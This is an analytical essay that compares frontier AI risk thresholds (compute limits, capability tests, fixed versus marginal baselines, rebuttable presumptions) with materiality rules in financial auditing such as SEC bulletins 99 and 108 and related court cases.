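A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will also cover more low-risk models over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford that much compute, and some of their models will be well behind the frontier by then. Those companies will have to meet the legal duties even though their models add little risk.

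A second gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the small one took 10^24, the small one falls below every threshold in the table. To address this, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

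The third is computation done after training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when given longer. Producing one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer answer takes a thousand times more computation and may solve a much harder problem. But it adds only about one part in 45 million to the computation used in training, and the legal thresholds do not count it.

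Compute resembles revenue in an audit in that both are steady and easy to verify but measure what people care about only indirectly. No source makes this comparison, but it helps explain why both fields keep the cruder measure. Compute is good enough for a threshold that only requires testing and reporting, but a threshold that required a halt would need a more direct measure of the danger.

### Measuring what a model can do

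A capability threshold has to specify who is using the model, what they are trying to do and what they could do without it. In Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The team is trying to design and deploy a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Without the model, it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

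Definitions for cyberattacks vary much more. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the companies' wording, and the thresholds differ even in the kind of comparison they make:

- Amazon asks whether the model gives a moderately skilled attacker material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".
- Magic, a developer of coding models, asks among other things whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities at least tenfold.
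- Meta compares automated attacks with the price of similar services on the black market, and also with the time that human experts would need.
- OpenAI's "Critical" level mostly avoids comparison. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Two developers could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions. Meta's comparison also depends on the black-market price of hacking. If that price falls, a model has to be even cheaper before it reaches the threshold, although it is no less dangerous.

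Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to real harm. They suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability attached to each. For example, suppose a phishing message is convincing 50% of the time, a convincing message gets past the filters 20% of the time, and the recipient falls for 10% of those that arrive. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). If a model makes 90% of messages convincing, the success rate rises to 1.8%. Ability at the first step has nearly doubled, but the attack still fails most of the time, and better filters could cancel the gain.

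The probabilities in such a network are often guesses, but writing them down shows which guess matters most and what evidence would improve it. A score on a test of message writing doesn't show either of these things.

### Tests that every model passes

A test also stops being useful once models can solve every problem on it, at which point researchers call it saturated. Suppose a laboratory has 40 hacking problems, and four successive models solve 18, 34, 40 and 40 of them. The last two models get the same score, although the fourth might be able to solve much harder problems.

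A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not whether its capability goes beyond that level. If the threshold is above the level tested by the hardest problem, even a perfect score can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Whether the developer must add safeguards then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for that ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The survey was far weaker evidence, because the respondents worked for the company and had to predict what further engineering might achieve.

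Auditors don't have this problem, because a sum of money has no maximum. AI developers can partly avoid it by measuring quantities that have no ceiling, such as how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert, or how much the model reduces the cost of a task. When developers replace an old test with a harder one, they should run some older models on both. Otherwise they can't tell from the new scores how much abilities have grown since the old test stopped registering gains.

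Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company choose its evidence after seeing the model, much as an auditor can choose a baseline after seeing the profit.

### Comparing with rival models or with a fixed year

The hardest choice is what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two approaches. A developer can compare the model's risk with a fixed historical baseline, such as the situation in 2023, or it can assess marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what is already possible, including with other companies' models.

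These can give very different answers. Suppose a policy requires safeguards when a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by more than 10 percentage points. With the best model of 2023, the chance was 5%. Different companies then release four models in turn, and the figures here are invented:

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Gain over the previous best model | Gain over 2023 |
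|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 7 points | 7 points |
| B | 20% | 8 points | 15 points |
| C | 29% | 9 points | 24 points |
| D | 38% | 9 points | 33 points |

None of the four models reaches the threshold when measured against the previous best model, even though the novice's chance of success has risen more than sevenfold. Every model from B onwards needs safeguards if the baseline is fixed instead.

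Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a fixed year. The specialist is someone the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit, and a footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The year is an example, not a strict definition, and the footnote applies only to this threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons similarly refers to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline predates modern chatbots, it makes the threshold easier to reach than a more recent one would.

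Other developers use a baseline that changes as new tools become available. In the Forum's June 2025 comparison of its members' policies, Microsoft measured the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model enables outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, measured against a fixed baseline, which is the fastest sustained pace the company observed before AI contributed much to the work. In the policy's example, effective training compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the pace means growing 81-fold (9 × 9). If the company instead compared each year with the last, an 81-fold year would become the baseline, and the next doubling would require a 6,561-fold increase.

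### The argument over marginal risk

Critics call the effect in the table "risk creep". Each developer adds a little risk, judges its own addition acceptable and leaves the next developer a higher starting point. The Forum, which represents the developers, acknowledges that small increases can compound into a large one without any model crossing a threshold. It also says that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for all the others. In the example, if someone released model C with no safeguards, a rival could release anything up to 39% and stay within the limit.

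Developers reply that a fixed baseline does not account for competition. A company that holds itself to the standards of 2023 may fall behind others that do not, and the Forum doubts that developers can keep to such a baseline without industry-wide standards. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that falls behind would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes in its policy, however, that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

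This reply has some merit. If an attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected rival model, adding safeguards to one more model prevents little harm but costs just as much, so the case for them is weaker. Similarly, under TSC's "total mix" test, leaving out a fact matters less if shareholders have already read it in a newspaper.

But a fact in the newspaper has reached the shareholders, whereas the claim that a rival's model is just as dangerous may be wrong. The rival's model may be less reliable than it looks, or its owner may block the relevant requests. The developer making the comparison can test the rival's public product but knows little about its internal protections, and has a commercial interest in concluding that they are poor.

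The argument can also become circular. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each says its own adds almost no risk because the other two exist. All three may be right, yet together they have created a serious risk that none of them accepts responsibility for. In financial auditing, by contrast, an auditor measures an error against the company's own accounts, and the limit does not rise when competitors' bookkeeping gets worse.

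OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first check thoroughly that weaker safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its policy requires it to explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how far the comparison influenced the decision. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must agree, as well as the chief executive. The company has also promised to say when a model poses significant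 risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

A fixed baseline also has practical problems. To measure what novices could do with only the AI of 2023, testers must find people who have not already learned from newer systems, and the old models may no longer be available. Other technology changes too, so some of the difference between 2023 and today is not due to AI. In time, every new model will exceed the old baseline by a wide margin, and the threshold will no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest.

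Auditors who rely on past results must adjust them for significant changes, such as the purchase of another business. This use of normalised profit suggests an approach for AI developers, though applying it to AI is an inference. A developer could keep 2023 as its baseline and publish any adjustment with the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell a deliberate change from gradual drift.

The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer does not depend on what competitors have done. The comparison with current rival models matters afterwards, when the developer decides which safeguards would still prevent harm. Dwyer and colleagues' advice to publish both figures applies here too, so model D's developer in the example would report a gain of 9 points over its nearest rival and 33 points over the 2023 baseline.

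## Choosing between a fixed number and a judgment

After choosing what to measure and what to compare it with, whoever sets a threshold must decide how much should depend on the measurement. They can use a bright line, a fixed figure that decides the case by itself, or have someone weigh the figure along with everything else they know about the model. Accountants started with a fixed figure, and American regulators and courts then had to work out how far anyone could rely on it.

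### Where the 5% rule came from

Auditors and finance staff, not a legislature or court, developed the 5% rule as a shortcut. Under its usual form, an error below 5% was immaterial unless something outrageous had happened, such as senior managers taking the company's money. Lawyers at the American firm Akin Gump wrote in 2002 that many auditors had traditionally looked for an effect of 5% to 10% before calling a discrepancy material.

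The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, declined in 1980 to set an official number for materiality. It had one study finding that auditors did not judge materiality uniformly and another suggesting that many of them used 5% to 10% of net income. Regulators had also issued guidelines for particular disclosures, ranging from 1% to 10%. The FASB concluded that no general standard could cover everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment".

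In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced a crackdown on accounting fraud. One of his complaints was that companies deliberately recorded errors below the usual percentage threshold and then called them immaterial. The SEC's staff responded with a bulletin in August 1999.

### What the SEC's staff changed

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) begins with a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Its managers and auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no single item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff reject this reasoning, writing that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

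The staff did not object to 5% as a first step. An error below it can support a preliminary assumption that the error is unlikely to be material. But the company and its auditor must then look at the circumstances, and a small error may well be material if it:

- affects an item that the company can measure precisely, rather than one it has to estimate
- masks a change in earnings or another trend
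- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss
- concerns a part of the business that the company has identified as important
- affects whether the company complies with regulations
- affects whether it complies with a loan agreement or another contract
- increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus
- helps to conceal an unlawful transaction.

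Several of these factors concern whether the error moves the company across a second threshold. In the staff's example, a two-cent error is 4% of earnings, so the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. Few investors would care if analysts had expected 45 cents, but if they had expected 51, the error made a result below expectations look like one above them.

Small gains in a model's abilities could matter for the same reason, although the staff were writing only about accounts. A model that scores two points higher on a test of laboratory knowledge is usually not much more dangerous, but it may be if the extra points come from the one step where novices had always failed.

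The nine factors are not a complete list. The staff also wanted companies to consider the combined effect of small errors, and not to assume that small deliberate errors are immaterial. The staff said managers who expect an error to move the share price significantly should take that into account, but agreed with the FASB that the likely market reaction is too blunt a test to use alone.

### How the courts treated percentages

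The bulletin expresses SEC staff views and is not a rule, but judges soon adopted its approach. The leading early case was *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), which Akin Gump describes. Citizens had reported more than 50 consecutive years of rising revenue and earnings. Investors alleged that managers had recorded some 1995 revenue in 1996 to keep the run going. The trial judge dismissed the case because the amount was only 1.7% of revenue. The Second Circuit reversed because the delay had allegedly protected the 50-year trend and helped the company meet analysts' forecasts.

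The same court relied on the percentage when it upheld the dismissal of *ECA v. JPMorgan Chase* (2009). Shareholders said the bank had listed about $2 billion of disguised loans to Enron, the collapsed energy company, as trading assets. The court called 5% "a good starting place" and noted that the amount was less than a third of 1% of the bank's total assets. It then considered the qualitative factors and found that none of them made the misclassification material.

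In *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011), the percentages were also low, but other circumstances suggested that the omitted information could be material. Blackstone, an investment firm, had sold shares to the public without disclosing trouble at two companies it had invested in. One investment was about 0.4% of the assets Blackstone managed and the other about 3.6%, so the trial judge dismissed the case. The Second Circuit revived it, partly because both investments belonged to the private equity division, Blackstone's flagship business. The larger one made up more than 9% of that division's assets.

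These cases show why a number is still useful even when it no longer settles the question by itself. A judge can use it as a starting point, and can dismiss weak claims based on it when nothing else points to a problem.

The Supreme Court has been more hostile to bright-line rules. In *Basic v. Levinson*, it rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court accepted that this rule would be easier to follow, but said that treating any single fact as always decisive would catch some unimportant cases and miss some important ones.

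The defendant in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) made about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy, Zicam. Doctors had told Matrixx that some users had lost their sense of smell, but it kept forecasting strong growth. The company argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to show a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this bright line, pointing out that doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence. It added that the mere existence of such reports is not enough, and that their source, content and context matter.

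Developers face this question when they run trials comparing novices who use a model with novices who do not. Suppose 4 of 80 novices complete a dangerous task without the model and 8 of another 80 complete it with the model. The success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point fall to a 13-point rise. A developer that treated "not significant" as "below the threshold" would be making Matrixx's argument, and it could make a favourable result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

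### The costs of asking for judgment

Akin Gump's lawyers accepted that courts had endorsed the bulletin but warned that it would be expensive to follow, because managers' intentions are often unclear and auditors are poorly placed to determine them. They also warned that judges would be less able to dismiss lawsuits early, because materiality now depended on the facts of each case.

The lawyers also raised a question of fairness. In the Sunbeam accounting case, the auditor defended his approval of the company's accounts by saying that the disputed entries fell within the 5% to 10% range that auditors used at the time, before the bulletin came out. A developer could face similar hindsight if it judged a model by one year's accepted tests and critics assessed that decision by the next year's standards.

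In March 2008, a securities lawyer complained to an SEC advisory committee that people were reading the bulletin too broadly. The lawyer said it covered only the narrow question of whether circumstances can make a small error material, and wanted the SEC to stop people from using it as a general test of materiality.

About 1,000 of some 12,000 public companies had restated their accounts in 2007. The lawyer argued that investors could not tell which restatements mattered, and that some companies had restated because doing so was least likely to attract criticism. The bulletin may not have been the cause, since companies had also started to comply with strict new internal-control rules in those years. But the complaint shows that a judgment standard can make people too cautious as well as too lenient.

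### What companies did with the discretion

It is normally hard to see how managers make these judgments, but *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, studies them using letters between companies and the SEC. When a company discloses an error that it considers immaterial, the SEC's staff sometimes ask it to explain why, and they later publish the letters. Companies disclosed 2,748 such errors between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked for explanations in 116 cases, about 4%, and the researchers could read the letters for 108 of those cases.

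The explanations had little in common with a 5% rule. In 76 cases, the managers compared the error with earnings. Half of these companies reported that the error had changed at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more, and three-quarters reported a change of at least 7.9%. Yet 5% of pre-tax income is the figure that the manuals of six of the eight largest audit firms recommend or require.

Sara Lee, the food company, was typical in some ways. It had found errors, and correcting them reduced its 2009 profit by $12 million. In a 13-page reply to the SEC, the company reported effects above 5% in several periods but concluded that the errors would not have changed any reasonable person's mind about the company. The SEC asked no further questions.

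In about half of the periods where an error exceeded 5%, the company had made almost no profit or much less than usual, so even a small error was a large percentage. The large percentages in the other half are harder to explain.

Acito and colleagues also checked the managers' 69 claims that a baseline was abnormally low, nearly all of which were about earnings. They divided each supposedly low figure by the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 cases the ratio was at least one, so the figure was not low by that measure. Excluding three companies that were close to breaking even left 12 suspect claims, or 17%. When they compared each figure with the periods just before and after it, they found 18 suspect claims, or 26%.

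The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims. It challenged about 16% of the explanations for any reason and explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases. It was more likely to object when a company admitted that one of the bulletin's nine factors counted against it. About 40% of companies admitted this and still called the error immaterial.

The researchers thought the SEC's restraint was defensible because the judgments are subjective and there was little sign of manipulation. In particular, managers were no more likely to leave out the periods with the largest errors.

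The sample also has limits. The SEC tends to ask about difficult cases, so the average error in the sample was 4.6% of earnings, compared with 2.9% for the rest. Companies may have improved their reasoning after the SEC's letter arrived. The study also excludes errors that companies treated as material from the start, so it cannot show how often errors above 5% led to a full restatement.

Even so, managers in these letters mostly used circumstances to excuse large errors, while the SEC's staff had introduced qualitative factors to catch small errors that mattered. The bulletin does not address the managers' use. A developer that assesses its own model is in much the same position as those managers. If its policy lets judgment override a number in both directions, it will have more reason to judge that its model is below the threshold than above it.

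### When a number is worth the trouble

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves much of that to be decided afterwards. Rules take more work to write because someone has to research the right answer in advance, but they are easier to apply because people don't have to work out the answer in every case. A rule is therefore more attractive when the same situation comes up often.

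The comparison reduces to a short formula. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule, S the saving each time someone applies it, and n the number of cases it will cover before it goes out of date. The rule is cheaper when:

n × S > W

Suppose finding a test score that reliably tracks danger costs an extra $9 million, and each use of the score saves $1.8 million compared with a full argument about the model. The score pays for itself after five models. A developer that releases three major models a year would lose money if the test lasted only a year. If twelve such developers shared the test, it would cover 36 models and save about $65 million, before subtracting the $9 million.

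These invented figures suggest that fixed numbers make more sense for a regulator or an industry body than for one company. OpenAI has called for shared limits without naming a number, so each company would still have to interpret the limit for itself, and most of the saving would disappear.

The formula doesn't account for mistakes. A badly chosen number costs little to apply but leads to wrong answers, and a party with a stake in the outcome may make biased judgments however much it spends on them. Both problems are more serious when the harm is catastrophic.

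Kaplow's point about frequency also helps explain why auditors use both methods. Planning happens in every audit, so using a percentage saves a lot of time. Disputes over a particular error are rarer and more varied, so auditors give them more individual attention. Anthropic made a similar division in its 2024 policy. It dropped fixed tests for whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, but kept numerical triggers for a full assessment, which was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

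### Anthropic's path from tests to argument

Anthropic has tried several approaches between a fixed number and a judgment, and has published its reasons for the changes. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, required assessments every three months, along with preset tests and a sixfold safety buffer, both of which Anthropic later dropped.

After a year, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short of those requirements. It finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their methods. It also replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

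Some of these complaints are fair, because a fixed rule had made an improvement in testing look like a violation. But the rule also made the shortfalls easy to see. A three-day delay would be much harder to identify if the policy had only required a persuasive argument.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the new procedure. Staff compiled a report explaining why the threshold was still far away, then sent it to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

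One clear advantage of this change was that the 2024 policy required Anthropic to explain why it believed a model was safe. Under a fixed test, a model that scored low was below the threshold even if the test was poor. Critics replied that the company had replaced precise definitions with descriptions that outsiders could not check, and was in effect asking them to trust it.

The February 2026 version went further, replacing the lists of exact controls for future models with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" but acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment.

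Anthropic gave its reasons in a post published with the February version. Its capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are available before such studies end.

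That is good evidence against treating a single test score as final, but weaker evidence against having a number at all. When the results were unclear, Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It was already acting as though a high score created a presumption of danger, and it could have written that presumption into the policy.

Anthropic's experience also offers some support for precise requirements. It had defined the ASL-3 safeguards in detail, and it says that standard led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, and in 2026 it restructured the policy before reaching them. The difficulty of the higher standards may explain this better than their vagueness, since Anthropic doubted that any company could meet them alone. Still, staff can work towards a specified safeguard more easily than towards a strong argument.

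Researchers at GovAI were at first rather negative about the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy but became more positive after studying it. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new risk reports may therefore be more candid. But the researchers compare the new approach to grading one's own homework, because the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version of the reports.

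The point about incentives applies to both fixed numbers and judgments. A company that faces a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold will look for a favourable test if the policy uses a fixed number, or a favourable argument if it uses judgment. Making the immediate response less burdensome, for example by requiring safeguards that the developer can later remove, reduces that pressure in both cases.

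### What "significantly help" leaves open

Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons can depend heavily on how a single word, such as "significantly", is interpreted. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy applied the phrase "significantly help" to radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic said it required ASL-3 protections at that threshold because many more people might become able to cause such harm, and there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

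Anthropic has since narrowed the kinds of weapon but kept "significantly help", the phrase that decides how dangerous a model must be.

One difficulty is that people can measure help in different ways. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon, and consider two models with invented effects:

| Model | Success without it | Success with it | Relative increase | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
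| A | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 9 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times | 100 |

Model A looks more significant if the developer reports the ratio, and model B does if the developer reports the difference. The difference is the better guide to expected harm, because it gives the number of additional weapons. But nine additional weapons could still be a catastrophe, so a developer could not dismiss model A just because the change is less than one percentage point.

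A term like "uplift" covers several kinds of help. A model might save an expert a week of reading, or it might correct the mistake that would have made a novice give up. The expert could save many hours with little effect on the outcome. A developer that measures only the time saved could therefore overestimate the help to the expert and underestimate the help to the novice.

A threshold can become clearer without including a number. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Its current threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, depends instead on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. Two assessors could still disagree about that, but both could identify the tasks that otherwise need a world-leading specialist and check whether a capable team with the model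 can complete them.

Courts make vague words clearer by deciding cases. Ganino, ECA and Litwin give a lawyer a much better idea of when a 2% error matters than the word "material" alone. AI developers have few comparable decisions to consult. They could partly make up for this by publishing worked examples, including some that fall just short of the threshold, leaving out details that would help an attacker. An outsider could then check a new decision against the examples even without an exact definition of "significant".

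### A number that shifts the burden of proof

A rebuttable presumption combines a fixed number with judgment. If a model scores above the number, the developer must either treat it as dangerous or show that it is not. A score below the number does not protect the developer when other evidence points to danger.

Suppose the number is 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving:

| Score | Other evidence | Result |
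|---|---|---|
| 72% | None | The developer adds safeguards |
| 72% | A large trial rules out more than a small benefit to novices | The developer may leave them out |
| 54% | None | The developer need not add them |
| 54% | The model reliably solves the step at which most novices fail | The developer adds safeguards |

The SEC staff's bulletin contains only part of this design. An error below 5% is presumed immaterial until the circumstances suggest otherwise, but the staff set no presumption for larger errors. That gap may help explain why companies so easily defended errors of 20% or more.

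A policy with a presumption also has to specify how strong a rebuttal must be. The earlier example of costs and harms gave a cutoff of 1%, so the developer should add safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous is higher than that. Suppose 30% of models that score above 60% are dangerous. The developer runs a second test, which dangerous models pass as safe 10% of the time and harmless models pass 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

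(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = about 4.5%

That is a large improvement but still above 1%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the chance to about 0.5%, and the developer could then leave the safeguards out. But two tests by the same team often share weaknesses, so in practice the second would usually lower the chance by less.

The same calculation shows why a low score should not be a safe harbour. Suppose 0.5% of models scoring below 60% are dangerous, so the developer would normally do nothing. If it then finds a warning sign that appears in half of dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, the chance that its model is dangerous rises to about 2.5%, and the safeguards become worthwhile. Nobody has seen enough threshold crossings to estimate these percentages well, but writing them down forces a developer to say how much it trusts each test.

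The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way, through the presumption in Article 51 about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model reaches that figure or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts that argument.

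The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, relies on compute alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

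American securities law uses another design, in which the company can choose the number within limits. Companies must disclose certain environmental proceedings brought by governments. From 1982 the threshold was a possible penalty of $100,000, and by 2020 inflation had cut the value of that figure by more than half. The SEC then raised it to $300,000 and allowed companies to set their own threshold instead, provided it is reasonably designed to capture every material proceeding and does not exceed $1 million or 1% of the company's current assets, whichever is lower.

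A company with current assets of $70 million could therefore choose a threshold of up to $700,000, while one with $5 billion could go no higher than $1 million. A company must publish the threshold it chooses in every annual and quarterly report. It must also disclose any proceeding that is material to its business, even if the likely penalty is below that threshold.

No source applies this rule to AI, but it would fill a gap in Senate Bill 53, which lets developers choose their own capability thresholds without setting a ceiling. A regulator could let each developer choose the test and score that suit its models, require it to publish both, and cap the additional risk any choice may allow. The cap would be hard to set while risk estimates are so uncertain, but requiring publication would be easier and would let outsiders see which companies had chosen lenient thresholds.

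The strength of a presumption depends on how closely reviewers scrutinize the rebuttals. If they treat developers' rebuttals as the SEC treated the 69 claims about low baselines, companies will write a justification each time a model crosses the threshold and carry on as before. Some of this scrutiny can be simple. Acito and colleagues found the suspect claims by comparing one number with its average over the previous three years. A reviewer could compare a developer's explanation for a high score with its explanations for earlier models, and ask why it now dismisses a test it treated as evidence of safety when scores were low.

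## Adding up small items and leaving a margin for error

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if danger grows in small steps, because each step may stay below it. Accountants had the same problem with small errors, so they wrote rules for adding them together. They also leave a margin for undetected errors.

### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Under the SEC staff's 1999 bulletin, a company first considers each error by itself. If one error makes the accounts materially misleading, other errors cannot offset it. The company then adds up the errors that affect each subtotal and total, and considers whether they are material together.

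The first step matters when large errors cancel out. Suppose a manufacturer overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $100 million, reporting revenue of $1 billion instead of $900 million. Its profit is correct, but investors will think the business is about 11% larger than it is, so the accounts are still materially misleading.

At the second step, smaller errors may offset each other, but the staff urge particular care when one is an estimate and the other is not. Suppose a company overstated its cash by $3 million and believes it also set aside about $3 million too much for future warranty claims. It can count its cash but can only estimate the claims, so the net error of zero is also an estimate.

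AI developers can offset risks in a similar way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said that cyberattack abilities might not need stronger safeguards, for example because defenders could use similar abilities.

Applying the rule against offsetting to AI is an inference, and the rule carries over only in part. Overstated expenses don't correct an investor's belief about revenue, but a defender who fixes a software flaw does prevent attacks. A developer can reasonably count that benefit when deciding whether to release a model, but should leave it out when deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Otherwise, readers of its risk report may never learn that the dangerous ability exists.

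The warning about estimates applies more directly to AI safety policies. Testers can count the flaws a model exploits but can only guess how quickly thousands of organisations will fix them.

Some AI policies already call for judging risks both individually and together. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must decide whether each risk they identify is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic's current policy requires an assessment of each threat and of all the threats together. Both policies let the developer choose how to combine the risks.

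### An error that grows by $20 a year

Errors can also build up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that overstates a liability by a further $20 each year for five years. The bulletin gives no limit for this example, but suppose that an error above $50 is material:

| Year | Error added this year ("rollover") | Total error on the balance sheet ("iron curtain") |
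|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

A company using the rollover method counts only the error that arose in the current year, so it never reaches the limit. A company using the iron curtain method counts all the error on the balance sheet at year-end, whenever it arose, so it passes the limit in year 3. Before the bulletin, companies commonly used one method or the other.

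The rollover method lets an error grow until it is hard to correct. The SEC's staff knew of companies with false items so large that removing them would have materially distorted profit in the year of the correction. Some of these companies had concluded that they should leave the items in their accounts forever.

The iron curtain method has a different weakness, which is that it can miss an error in the current year's revenue. The bulletin gives an example of sales recorded too early. At the end of one year, a company records $110 of revenue that belongs to the next. A year later it does the same with $50. The second year's balance sheet is wrong by $50, which is the error the iron curtain method measures. But the second year's revenue is $60 too low, because it is missing $110 that belonged to it and includes $50 that did not. If the limit were $55, only the rollover method would catch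 the error.

Neither method is better in all circumstances, as the accounting expert Jack Ciesielski told CFO, a finance magazine. The SEC's staff therefore required companies to use both, and to adjust their accounts if an error was material under either one.

Correcting the whole error in one year can misstate that year's profit. If the company in the first example removes the full $100 in year 5, it reduces that year's expenses by $100, although only $20 of the error arose then, so its profit for year 5 is $80 too high. If $80 is material, the company has to correct the earlier years' accounts instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of them.

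The staff made it easier for companies to admit to old errors when first applying the bulletin. A company that had properly followed one method could correct its accumulated errors in its opening balances, without restating earlier years. In return, it had to disclose each error separately and explain when and how it arose.

That detail was useful because a small total can contain larger items that offset each other. For example, the adhesives maker H.B. Fuller reported a net adjustment of only $351,000, but the accounting blog AAO Weblog (2007) pointed out that it had several parts.

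### Six small upgrades

Suppose a developer releases six models in a row, each 1.3 times as capable as the one before on some measure. No source applies the 2006 bulletin to AI, but its two methods correspond to two ways of measuring this progress:

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
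| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 6 | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |

Comparing each model with the previous release works like the rollover method, and none of the six changes looks large. Comparing it with the last fully assessed model works like the iron curtain method. The problem grows faster than in accounting because improvements multiply. Six gains of 30% would total 180% if added, but they compound to about 380%.

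AI developers have less need than companies to make both comparisons. Accounting errors often reverse, as the early sales did, but models rarely become less capable. As long as each release is at least as capable as the one before, the gain since the last full assessment will be at least as large as the gain from the latest release.

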